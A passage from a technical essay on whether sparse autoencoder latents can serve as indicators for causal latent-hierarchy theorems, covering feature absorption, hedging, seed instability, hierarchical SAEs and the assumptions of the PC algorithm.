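Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the mixing that makes residual coordinates and many neurons poor indicators, so their latents are the natural next candidate. These latents could play either of two roles in a latent hierarchy theorem.

A researcher can treat SAE latents as estimates of the theorem's latent variables, which in this case are the features themselves, and then look for causal relations directly among the SAE latents, without needing pure children. But the researcher needs a reason to believe that the SAE found the true features, rather than one of many other dictionaries that reconstruct the vector equally well.

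SAE latents serve as indicators here, like answers to a questionnaire, and the latent variables are broader concepts above them. The SAE latents therefore don't have to match the network's features exactly, but they must meet the checklist, and every broader concept needs two or three of them as pure children.

### The case for SAE latents as indicators

In the earlier example, four features share the cause $L$, the first coordinate carries $f_1 + f_3$, and the rank test on coordinates gives two latent variables instead of one. An SAE with the right weights computes $z_1 = x_1 - x_3 = f_1$ and leaves the other three coordinates unchanged (ignoring its ReLU for now). The covariance matrix between $\{z_1, z_2\}$ and $\{z_3, z_4\}$ is again all ones, so its determinant is 0. The subtraction removes the noise $e_3$ from one side of the split and turns a shared coordinate into a pure child.

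An SAE can also overcome the shortage of coordinates. GPT-2's stream has 768 coordinates, and any linear functions of them have a covariance matrix of rank at most 768. The encoder's ReLU removes this limit. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both come from the single number $x$, but neither is a linear function of the other, so their covariance matrix has rank 2. A typical SAE on GPT-2 has 16,384 latents, enough for more than 5,000 broader concepts with three indicators each.

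SAE latents are zero on most tokens. This rules out the theorem of Li and colleagues, as it does for ReLU neurons, but the splits can still pass. Suppose that a broader concept $L$ is either present or absent, and that the SAE latents are independent of one another given $L$. The covariance of latents $i$ and $j$ is then $a_i a_j \mathrm{Var}(L)$, where $a_i$ is the difference that $L$ makes to the average value of latent $i$. This has the same form as in the linear model, so all three splits pass, whatever the distributions of the SAE latents. The result does not extend directly to groups of concepts, because two present-or-absent concepts have four joint states, and the rank can then be as high as 3.

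All of this assumes that training produces latents of the right kind, but nothing in the training objective rewards purity.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied what happens when one concept always implies a more general one. Suppose a network has a feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". An SAE that represents both faithfully needs two active latents on "short". It can reconstruct the activation equally well with one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column of the "short" latent and switching the "starts with S" latent off on that word. The latent for the general concept then fails to activate in some cases where the concept is present, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

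"A is for Absorption" first produced feature absorption in a toy model with four features and four SAE latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a feature that fired on 5 percent of inputs fired only alongside one that fired on 25 percent, the SAE absorbed the more common feature into the rarer one's latent. It still recovered the other two features perfectly.

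Absorption can remove or reverse the covariance between a parent concept and its child. If the parent fires on 20 percent of tokens and the child fires on 5 percent, always together with the parent, their covariance is $0.05 - 0.20 \times 0.05 = +0.04$. If absorption stops the parent's SAE latent from firing whenever the child fires, the two SAE latents never fire together, and the parent's fires on only 15 percent of tokens. The covariance is then $0 - 0.15 \times 0.05 = -0.0075$, so the nested concepts appear weakly anticorrelated. If absorption happens on only a fraction $a$ of the child's tokens, the covariance is $0.04 - 0.0475a$. This is zero when $a$ is about 0.84, so parent and child would appear unrelated, which is the kind of cancellation that rank faithfulness rules out.

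The parent concept's SAE latent equals $p(1 - c)$, where $p$ and $c$ are 1 when the parent and child concepts are present and 0 otherwise. Both concepts therefore cause the latent's value, although it was supposed to have only one cause.

Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first, but five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. After Chanin and colleagues removed this component, the "short" latent no longer affected the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.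 Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent dominates.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the usual account of absorption, in which a child takes over from its parent. It finds that 99.99 percent of the SAE latents that absorbed a first-letter concept were neither above nor below the letter's own latent in the ordering of concepts, and it describes them as overlapping concepts. The network's features could still be nested, because a latent that fires where its parent's latent does not fire can hardly have its active tokens contained in the parent's. The paper also reports that each absorbing latent accounts for only about 1 percent of the tokens that the letter's latent misses. Adding the absorbing latents back to an absorbed indicator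 could in principle repair it, but this would often require finding a hundred of them.

### Competition and splitting

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so one latent can become active only if another drops out. Suppose that exactly 13 of 256 latents fire on every input, and that the latents are exchangeable, meaning that they all behave alike and have no common cause. The number firing never varies, so its variance is zero. If each latent's firing has variance $v$ and each pair has covariance $c$,

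$$256v + 256 \cdot 255\,c = 0, \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{255} \approx -0.004$$

A correlation this small reaches the 5 percent significance threshold at about $(1.96 \times 255)^2$, or 250,000 samples. Researchers often record millions.

All the covariances are equal, so any four of these latents pass all three splits, and a search procedure would place a latent variable above the whole set. This is a mistake, because a single cause produces covariances $\lambda_i\lambda_j\sigma_L^2$. The product of the three covariances among any three indicators is then a square, so they can't all be negative, but a rank test ignores signs. If the latents do have a common cause, competition can also hide it. If the covariances are $\lambda_i\lambda_j - s$, where $s$ is the small amount due to competition, the determinant for $\{1,2\}$ against $\{3,4\}$ is $-s(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)(\lambda_3 - \lambda_4)$,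 so the rank rises from 1 to 2 whenever both pairs have unequal coefficients. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, which avoids the exact constraint on each input.

Mutually exclusive concepts cause the same trouble in any type of SAE. They often result from feature splitting, in which a concept with one latent in a small SAE has several narrower latents in a larger one. In a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Suppose these fire on 1 and 3 percent of tokens, respectively. If they were independent given "starts with L", their covariance would be $0.04 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 - 0.01 \times 0.03 = +0.0072$. But no token starts with both, so their covariance is $-0.0003$. In general, concepts that never occur together and have frequencies $p_i$ have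 covariances $-p_ip_j$, which pass every split whether or not the concepts belong to one family.

The best indicators of a broader concept would be narrower concepts that can occur together, such as "racket" and "umpire" in text about tennis. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, gives a condition under which an SAE will merge them. Let each child's direction be the parent's direction plus a residual of length $\alpha$, with the residuals at right angles, and let the SAE pay a price $\lambda$ for every active latent. When $k$ children fire together, giving each its own latent costs $\lambda k$. A single latent for the shared direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

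$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is infinite for one child, $2\alpha^2$ for two, and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as the number of children grows. Zhang calls this absorption too, although here the children disappear and the parent remains.

In this model, a large penalty per active latent removes the children that co-occur and would have been useful as indicators. Children that exclude one another keep their own latents, but their covariances do not show whether they share a parent. A smaller penalty makes merging less likely but makes the SAE less sparse.

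### Hedging

Absorption and splitting get worse as SAEs get wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that making an SAE narrower causes a different problem. An SAE with too few latents to represent every feature separately can lower its reconstruction error by mixing part of an unrepresented feature into the latent of a correlated one. In a toy model with a single SAE latent, one feature fired on 25 percent of inputs and another fired on a fifth of those inputs. The latent learned the more common feature plus about a quarter as much of the other.

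This contaminates several indicators at once if they all correlate with the missing feature. In the base example, let $u = L + e_u$ be a fifth child of $L$ with no SAE latent of its own, where $e_u$ also has variance 1. Suppose that a quarter of it leaks into two latents, so that $z_1 = f_1 + u/4$ and $z_3 = f_3 + u/4$. Then

$$\Sigma_{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.625 & 1.25 \\ 1.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

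with determinant 0.0625. The second canonical correlation is about 0.023, so a rank test tends to report a second latent variable once it has 7,000 samples or more.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. Without hedging, they would move no farther along the new directions than along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far worse at 4,096 and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. They expect hedging to be the norm because SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the network has features, and nearly all features correlate with some others.

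### Disagreement between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same data can also contain different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. They found that 42 percent of latents were shared for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160m, and 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear meanings.

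In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. They compared only decoder directions, and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. With 64 active latents per token, 52.2 percent of latents were stable and 9.8 percent were unstable. With an SAE that used ReLU and a sparsity penalty, 81.0 percent were stable and 0.3 percent were unstable, but it explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

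These rates matter because each broader concept needs several indicators. If stable latents were scattered at random, three indicators from the TopK SAE would all be stable only about 14 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the ReLU SAE. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to be rare and to respond to surface details such as word fragments, and that removing them does little harm to the reconstruction. A researcher could therefore train several SAEs and keep only the latents that recur. A plausible explanation is not enough reason to keep a latent, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also received plausible automatic explanations, though few of their latents recurred.

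Unstable latents also lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 20 features in a plane within a 32-dimensional space and found that different runs recovered much the same plane but different directions in it. Such a group resembles a latent atomic cover, whose members we cannot distinguish using the data. Since Kong and colleagues' theorem allows observed variables to be vectors, one could use the projection onto the whole subspace as a single variable if the theorem's other conditions hold.

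The severity of the disagreement depends partly on training choices. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise consistency, matches latents across runs and averages their similarity. It chose each SAE's settings to maximise that average and found that consistency rose steadily during training. Its ranking of SAE types differs from those in the other two studies. A standard SAE did worse than TopK because it had more of the very rare latents. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, concludes that researchers should establish stable features before they look for causal structure, including the relations across tokens that a temporal SAE is designed to find.

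Stability doesn't establish purity, though. Absorption follows from the training objective, so every run may well leave the same gap in the same latent.

### SAEs designed to be hierarchical

Some researchers build a hierarchy into the SAE itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE with 16 or 64 latents to each latent of a larger one. The small SAE runs only if its parent latent is active, and it keeps only its strongest latent. Trained on Gemma 2 2B, this design learned, for example, a "marriage" latent with "divorce" and "engagement" beneath it. It showed less absorption on the first-letter test than an ordinary SAE.

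These rules also create problems for a causal test. A lower-level latent can't fire without its parent, and latents with the same parent never fire together, regardless of the text. A rank test that included both levels would partly detect dependencies imposed by the SAE's design. The top-level latents would be safer indicators because the SAE imposes no parent on them, although they still compete for a fixed number of places.

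Matryoshka SAEs impose a weaker structure. One version requires the first few hundred latents to reconstruct the vector on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and discourages gaps in those concepts. Chanin and colleagues found that this reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the innermost group is in effect a very narrow SAE.

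Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six SAE designs. They used activations from image models and the image-patch activations of Gemma 4, so their results may not carry over to text. For all but Muchane and colleagues' design, which comes with its own hierarchy, they linked two latents as parent and child if the broader one was usually active when the narrower one was. They built the graphs from 500,000 images and scored them on another 500,000. They tested whether a child is more specific than its parent, whether siblings are similar, and whether parent and child activate together as the hierarchy implies.

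Even an ordinary TopK SAE had some hierarchical structure. About a third of its latents entered the graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar, but the hierarchies were shallow. Only the Matryoshka design that trains the same SAE to work at several levels of sparsity went well beyond two levels, with about 1,150 latents at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for TopK. In one of its groups, a "birds" latent sat above latents for various kinds of bird and also for angels. Muchane and colleagues' design kept parents and children active together, as its rules require, but its children were rarely more specific than their parents.

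Grandien and colleagues also found a soft form of absorption in every design, in which the parent and child latents are both active but the parent's activation weakens as the child's strengthens. This is harder to notice than an inactive parent latent, but it also makes the parent's latent depend on the child concept. Their method for linking latents also tends to miss complete absorption. In the example with frequencies of 20 and 5 percent, the parent's latent is never active when the child's is, so the method would not link the two concepts even though they are nested.

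These graphs link SAE latents only to other SAE latents, so they treat the latents as estimates and do not identify any causes above them. Other studies sort SAE latents into levels by timestep or position, then look for hidden causes.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) also used SAE latents as estimates in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, an explicitly causal study of a language model. They recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium while it read questions from three reasoning benchmarks, then averaged the vectors over all the tokens of each prompt to get one vector of 1,024 numbers. For each benchmark, they trained an SAE with 256 latents on 300 prompts, with exactly 13 latents active for each prompt.

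They then took the 64 most frequently active latents and fitted a linear model in which each is a weighted sum of the others. Their fitting method, DAGMA, penalises cycles so that the result is a directed acyclic graph, in which no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6 percent of the possible number.

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues define a Causal Fidelity Score. They set one SAE latent to zero, measure the average change in the latents it points to, and compare the effect for 20 selected latents with the effect for 20 random ones. Selecting the latents with the most outgoing arrows gave a score of 5.654. Selecting those with the highest variance gave 3.382, selecting the most active ones without using the graph gave 2.479, and random selection gave 1.032.

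These scores describe the fitted model, not GPT-2. Meherab and colleagues compute the change by multiplying the latent's total activation by the average weight of its outgoing arrows in the graph, without running GPT-2 with the latent removed. A latent without outgoing arrows has an effect of zero by definition, so selecting latents with many arrows is bound to score well. Many of the individual ratios reached the cap of 10 for this reason. Meherab and colleagues point this out and conclude that the true score would be higher still. The graph's most connected latents have large effects within the graph, but whether they do in GPT-2 remains open.

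The study's one clear advantage for a latent hierarchy theorem is that each sample is a separate prompt, which is closer to an independent draw than neighbouring tokens are. Other choices make its SAE latents less suitable for reuse as indicators. The SAE has only 256 latents for a 1,024-coordinate vector, so hedging is likely to be severe. With 300 samples, a rank test would usually miss a second canonical correlation below about 0.11, and competition among the 13 active latents would be undetectable.

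The training loss causes a more basic conflict:

$$\|\hat h - h\|^2 + 0.05\,\|c\|_1 + 0.1\,\|\mathrm{OffDiag}(\Sigma_c)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the averaged vector, $c$ is the vector of SAE latents, and the last term is the sum of the squared covariances between different latents. Rank tests use these same covariances. If an SAE reduced the term to zero, its latents would have no covariance with one another, and a rank test would find no latent variables above them, however many there were. Meherab and colleagues could not measure how strong the effect was because a bug spoiled their comparison with an SAE trained without the term.

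Their graph also has no hidden parents, so every dependence must appear as an arrow between SAE latents. In the base example, each pair of the four indicators is still correlated after accounting for the other two. A graph without $L$ needs six arrows to represent this, although none of the indicators affects another. Some of the 226 to 260 arrows may therefore reflect broader concepts that the method could not include.

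### Testing whether an SAE latent has one cause

Purity is a claim about causes, so the most direct way to check it is to compare SAE latents with the true values of the concepts. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a score for this, T-MEX (Test-based Measurement EXclusivity). The paper defines a variable as exclusively measuring a concept if that concept is its only causal parent.

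For each pair of a learned variable and a true concept, the method tests whether the two are independent given all the other concepts. If the test rejects independence, the method draws an arrow from the concept to the variable. T-MEX is the number of differences between these arrows and the ones the researcher expected, so lower is better. Even a perfect set of variables may not score zero, because a test at the 5 percent level has up to a 5 percent chance of adding each arrow that should be absent.

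The test detects the fault in the absorption example. The parent's SAE latent is $p(1-c)$, so among tokens where the parent concept is present, the latent still depends on whether the child concept is present. The test therefore finds an unexpected arrow from the child, and the score is 1 instead of 0. A simple correlation would not reveal the fault, since the SAE latent and the parent concept correlate at 0.84.

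Yao and colleagues show the same weakness of simpler measures in a simulation with three correlated causes. Because of the correlation, a well-trained variable that measured only the first cause still predicted the other two with an $R^2$ of 0.75 and 0.80. When they deliberately mixed the other two causes into the variable, its $R^2$ was still 0.94 for the first cause and actually fell for the other two. T-MEX rose from 0.12 to 2.00, correctly matching the number of extra causes.

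The test requires concept values and SAE latents for the same inputs, but nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model. Labels can supply some of them. For example, a token's first letter and whether the token is the word "short" are both easy to label, so one could test whether the "starts with S" latent still depends on the word once the first letter is known. But labels cover only the concepts someone thought to label, so a latent with an unlabelled second cause would still pass.

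Planted concepts avoid this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and no two siblings can fire together. None of the SAE types they trained recovered the features perfectly, though Matryoshka SAEs came closest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether common quality scores reflect how well an SAE recovers the true features. Its measures match each SAE latent to the single feature it fits best, so unlike T-MEX, they don't test for a second cause.

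Running T-MEX on the whole benchmark would be impractical because an SAE of the recommended width, 4,096, would need 67 million tests, each controlling for 16,383 other features. Testing a single tree, which has 85 features, is more manageable. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests.

The benchmark could also test the theorems. Besides the trees, it makes features fire together through 25 shared random factors, which act as hidden causes. Each factor can currently influence any feature, so the features are not pure children. But users can change any part of the model, so they could give each factor a few features of its own. Rank tests on the SAE latents should then recover a known set of causes. If the tests fail on data where every feature is a direction by construction, they are unlikely to succeed on a real network.

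## Sparse autoencoder latents sorted into levels by timestep or position

A single SAE gives a flat list of latents, but researchers can train SAEs at several stages of a model's computation and treat each stage as one level of a hierarchy. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators and supports the approach with an identifiability theorem. One version of the paper covers only images, while the other adds a theorem about text and an experiment on a language model.

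The image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the main model in the paper, timesteps count down from about 1,000 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image. The overall layout settles before the details do. Kong, Xie and colleagues therefore treat SAE latents at timestep 899 as high-level concepts, those at 500 as mid-level and those at 100 as low-level.

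### Concepts as effects of their parts

In most latent hierarchy theorems, general concepts cause more specific ones. Kong, Xie and colleagues reverse the causal direction. In their model, eyes and a mouth are causes of "face", because a face exists only when its parts are present and fit together.

They call this a hierarchical selection model. Selection means that a variable determines which cases enter the data, and this selection can make the causes of that variable depend on one another. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins repeatedly and records only the tosses that match. In the record, each coin's result perfectly predicts the other's, although neither coin affects the other and they have no common cause.

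Selection can also imitate a latent common cause exactly. Let $f_1$ to $f_4$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 5, and keep each draw with probability

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}(f_i - f_j)^2\Big)$$

so that draws with similar values are more likely to survive. The surviving draws are Gaussian, with variances of 2 and covariances of 1. That is also the distribution of the base example, in which the four variables are indicators of $L$, if $L$ and the noises are Gaussian. No test on these four variables could tell the two explanations apart, so the direction of the arrows has to come from an assumption or from other evidence.

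### The theorem for images

The visual theorem treats an image and its paired text as observed. Activations do not appear in it. Several levels of latent concepts lie between the image and the text. Each concept is a cause of concepts one level up, and the most abstract concepts cause the text variables.

At every level, a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse) must take the concepts and independent noise to the image, so every concept must be exactly recoverable from the image. A photograph in which tall grass hides a car's wheels would violate this if "wheel" is one of the concepts. The concepts at each level must also have a smooth probability density given the level above.

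Another condition, sufficient variability, requires the parts to respond to the whole in different enough ways. If a concept has $n$ parents, it must have at least $n+1$ values at which the log-density of those parents has suitably different slopes. A concept that is either present or absent has only two values, so it could have at most one parent.

Sparse connectivity takes the place of pure children. For each lower-level concept $\tilde Z$, some set of its children must have $\tilde Z$ as their only common parent:

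$$\bigcap_{Z \in \mathbf{Z}} \mathrm{Pa}(Z) = \{\tilde Z\}, \qquad \mathbf{Z} \subseteq \mathrm{Ch}(\tilde Z)$$

Suppose "car" has the parents "wheel" and "door", and "bicycle" has the parents "wheel" and "pedal". "Wheel" meets the new condition because it is the only parent they share, even though neither is a pure child of "wheel". A single pure child would also be enough to meet the condition, so it is weaker than requiring a pure child.

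It also allows more concepts for the same number of children. The condition in effect requires that no concept's set of children lie inside another's. Four higher-level concepts can therefore be the children of six lower-level ones, each with a different pair. If every lower-level concept needed a pure child of its own, there could be at most four lower-level concepts.

Concepts that always occur together fail the condition. Kong, Xie and colleagues give the example of a knight and a horse, which a model would learn as one concept if they never appeared apart. A concept can also fail when the dependence runs only one way. If "saddle" contributes only to concepts that also include "horse", then "horse" is a parent of every child of "saddle", and "saddle" fails even though many horses appear without one. Nested concepts like these also lead to absorption in SAEs.

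The theorem compares the true model with any other model that produces the same distribution of observed data, satisfies the first two conditions, and gives no concept more parents than it has in the true model. Every concept in the second model then corresponds to exactly one true concept. The proof works downwards from the text. Each text variable identifies the block of top-level concepts connected to it, and the overlaps between blocks isolate single concepts. This step reuses the two-view result from the 2023 theorem of Kong, Huang and colleagues. The recovered concepts then replace the text variables when the proof moves to the next level down.

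### Whether superposition allows an invertible map

The visual theorem's conditions concern images and concepts, so superposition inside a network does not affect the theorem unless a researcher substitutes the residual stream for the image.

A diffeomorphism preserves the number of dimensions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, enough for many concepts and much noise. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates. If it represents 16,384 features as directions, the map from feature values to the residual stream vector sends at least 14,080 independent directions in feature space to zero, so very different combinations of features produce the same vector.

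Sparsity can make the feature values recoverable from the vector, but it doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the feature values $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ both give the zero vector. If at most one feature is active at a time and its value is never negative, the vector determines which feature is active and how strongly. But the allowed values then form three rays that meet at a point, so they have no smooth density over a three-dimensional region, and the map is not a diffeomorphism in the theorem's sense.

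A higher level with fewer than 2,304 concepts could still meet the condition if the rest of the vector were recoded as noise. But the theorem requires an invertible map at every level, including the level of the features.

### The theorem for text

The text theorem treats tokens as the observed variables. Tokens cause the concepts at the first level, and concepts at each level cause those above them. The observed variables are therefore causes, whereas the theorems that use rank tests on indicators treat observed variables as effects.

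Because tokens are discrete, the conditions do not involve smooth maps. One condition, which Kong, Xie and colleagues call minimal supports, requires the tokens that are not parents of a concept to have a different distribution for each value of that concept when certain related latent variables are held fixed. For example, if "refund" and "broken" are the parents of the concept "complaint", the distribution of the other words in the document must also vary with "complaint", so those words provide a second source of evidence about it.

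A no-twins condition requires any two latent variables to have different sets of neighbours. The maximality condition requires that no latent variable can be split further without breaking the no-twins condition or the independences that the graph implies. The proof first identifies the concepts adjacent to the tokens, then uses them to identify the next level, and so on upwards.

Superposition is no obstacle to this theorem either, because the theorem doesn't involve the network's activations. It gives conditions under which the text determines the concepts. Whether an SAE latent is one of those concepts depends on how well the SAE and the network match the theorem's model.

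### What the image experiments used

For Stable Diffusion, Kong, Xie and colleagues trained an SAE at each of the three timesteps. Each SAE had 5,120 latents, of which 10 could be active at once. For each of 10,000 samples from a captioned image dataset, they coded every latent at each timestep as 1 if it was among the most active and 0 otherwise. They then ran the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring a causal graph, on these binary variables.

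The SAE latents stand for the theorem's latent variables, not its observed variables. One resulting graph links a latent for a whole cat face at timestep 899 to one for the central face at timestep 500, and to latents for the eyes and the mouth at timestep 100.

Two further experiments tested whether noisier timesteps carry broader concepts. The first measured the share of the image where each leading latent was active. The second removed the strongest latent while the model generated images from 10,000 prompts, then compared the results with the originals using LPIPS and DINO similarity. LPIPS measures visible difference and is 0 for identical images, while DINO similarity compares images through another network and is 1 for identical images.

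| Timestep | Pixels covered, top latent | Pixels covered, average of top ten | LPIPS after removal | DINO similarity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.220 | 0.903 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The latents at timestep 899 clearly cover more of the image than those at 500 or 100. The gap between 500 and 100 is small on both measures of coverage, so the evidence for three distinct levels is weaker than for two. The removal results are harder to interpret because a change at timestep 899 has most of the generation left to spread, so any disturbance might have a larger effect there. Removing a random direction of the same size at each timestep would show how much of the difference is due to the concepts.

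Steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, gives more specific evidence. Steering the face latent altered the cat's whole face and fur, while steering an eye latent altered mainly the eyes. This fits a hierarchy in which the whole affects its parts. In a selection model, however, the whole is an effect of its parts, so changing the whole would not change the parts.

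Kong, Xie and colleagues present the selection model as a description of natural data. A generator can still sample a whole before its parts, just as a statistician can sample an effect before its causes. If it does, steering tests the order in which the generator samples them, not the direction of the arrows in the selection model.

Sorting latents by timestep also helps with image editing. When the researchers added a tabby pattern to cats, their method preserved more of the original image than an SAE without the hierarchy did, with similarity scores of 0.93 and 0.83 respectively. The scores were 0.91 and 0.83 for adding mountains, but nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.95, for replacing a rock with a tree stump. These edits depend on choosing the right timestep, so they are stronger evidence for the levels than for any particular arrow.

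The method also worked on Flux.1-Schnell, a transformer that generates an image in four steps. The SAE had 12,288 latents for a vector of 3,072 numbers, which makes this the image experiment closest to a language model's residual stream. On prompts designed to elicit nudity, suppressing one latent reduced the rate at which a detector found nudity from 27.15 to 3.31 percent.

### SAE sparsity and the theorem's constraint

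Kong, Xie and colleagues argue that a sparse SAE approximates the theorem's limit on the number of parents. In an ablation, they varied the number of active latents at timestep 500 and examined 100 generated images of pandas. With 4 active latents, the average overlap between the regions that different latents covered was 0.108, and together the latents covered 26 percent of the image. With 10, the overlap was 0.089 and the coverage 48 percent, and with 100 they were 0.235 and 37 percent. Ten active latents therefore gave the least overlap and the most coverage, although the difference in overlap between 4 and 10 was small compared with the variation between images. With 4 active latents, the causal graph was too sparse to explain the image, and with 100 it became denser.

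The ablation shows that SAE sparsity affects how readable the graph is. But the theorem limits how many parents each concept has across the whole graph, while an SAE limits how many latents are active on one input. If a high-level latent is active in 200 images and ten lower-level latents are active in each, up to 2,000 different lower-level latents could occur with it, and all of them are possible parents. The true number of parents is also unknown, so a researcher cannot check that the learned graph stays within the limit.

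The training objectives also differ. The theorem applies to a model that reproduces the distribution of images and text through its hierarchy of concepts. Each SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activations at its own timestep, so the PC algorithm alone infers how latents from different SAEs are related.

### What the PC algorithm assumes

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes how PC works. PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if the two variables are independent, either unconditionally or after conditioning on some of their neighbours. It then looks for variables $A$ and $C$ that both connect to $B$ but not to each other. If PC removed the edge between $A$ and $C$ without conditioning on $B$, then $B$ must be their common effect, and PC draws $A \to B \leftarrow C$. Further rules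 orient some of the other edges, and the rest stay undirected.

With unlimited data, the result is correct up to these undirected edges if the samples are independent, every independence in the data is due to the graph, and no two variables share an unmeasured cause. Chakraborty and Shojaie (2022), in *Nonparametric Causal Structure Learning in High Dimensions*, also assume that no unmeasured variable determines which samples enter the data.

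In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the prompt is an unmeasured common cause. The network receives it at every timestep, so the word "panda" can directly affect latents at timesteps 899, 500 and 100. The theorem treats the text as observed, but the variables given to PC do not include it. Two latents that both respond to the prompt will usually stay dependent whatever other latents PC holds fixed, and PC will then keep the edge between them. A PC graph, like Meherab and colleagues' graph of latents from one layer, cannot represent an unmeasured common cause. A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for such causes and can sometimes detect them.

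The ban on selection conflicts with the theorem's model. Eyes and mouths tend to occur together in photographs. In a selection model, this is because images whose parts do not form a face are rare. PC draws "eyes" and "mouth" as joint causes of "face" only if it finds them independent without holding "face" fixed. If they are instead dependent overall but independent given "face", as one would expect in ordinary photographs, PC rules out "face" as their common effect, contrary to the graph the theorem assumes.

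Exact functional relations cause a different failure. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which $Y$ is a function of $X$. PC removes the edge between $Y$ and $Z$ because $Y$ adds no information about $Z$ once $X$ is known. It also removes the edge between $X$ and $Z$ because they are independent given $Y$, so $Z$ is left unconnected. If low-level parts fully determined a mid-level concept, PC could cut the link from that concept to the top level in the same way. Stable Diffusion is partly protected because the researchers used a sampler that adds fresh noise between steps.

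### The effect of binary coding

Binarizing activations can also cause errors in PC. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that two variables can appear dependent when a test conditions only on a discretized version of the variable that separates them.

For example, let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be standard Gaussian variables in a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent given $X_2$. Code each variable as 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Whether $X_2$ is coded 1 or 0, the codes for $X_1$ and $X_3$ still have a correlation of about 0.14 given that code. With 10,000 samples, a test detects this easily. PC would then keep an edge between the lowest and highest levels that it should have removed.

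Sun and colleagues' test corrects for such coding if the original variables are Gaussian after a separate transformation of each. A list of the most active latents does not quite fit their setting, because whether a latent makes the list also depends on how active the other latents are. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* that even a corrected test loses power when the data have only two values. This loss is avoidable because the SAE provides the original activations. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), coarse coding makes tests more stable in very small samples, but coding errors can spread from single tests to the graph's edges and their directions.

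The number of tests makes this problem more serious. Across 1,000 images, about 1,400 different latents appeared among the ten most active. These form about 980,000 pairs, and PC tests each pair before holding other variables fixed. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, a tutorial, notes that one wrong test can affect the whole structure. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) shows that PC's output can be wrong even when it has no internal conflicts, so errors may go undetected.

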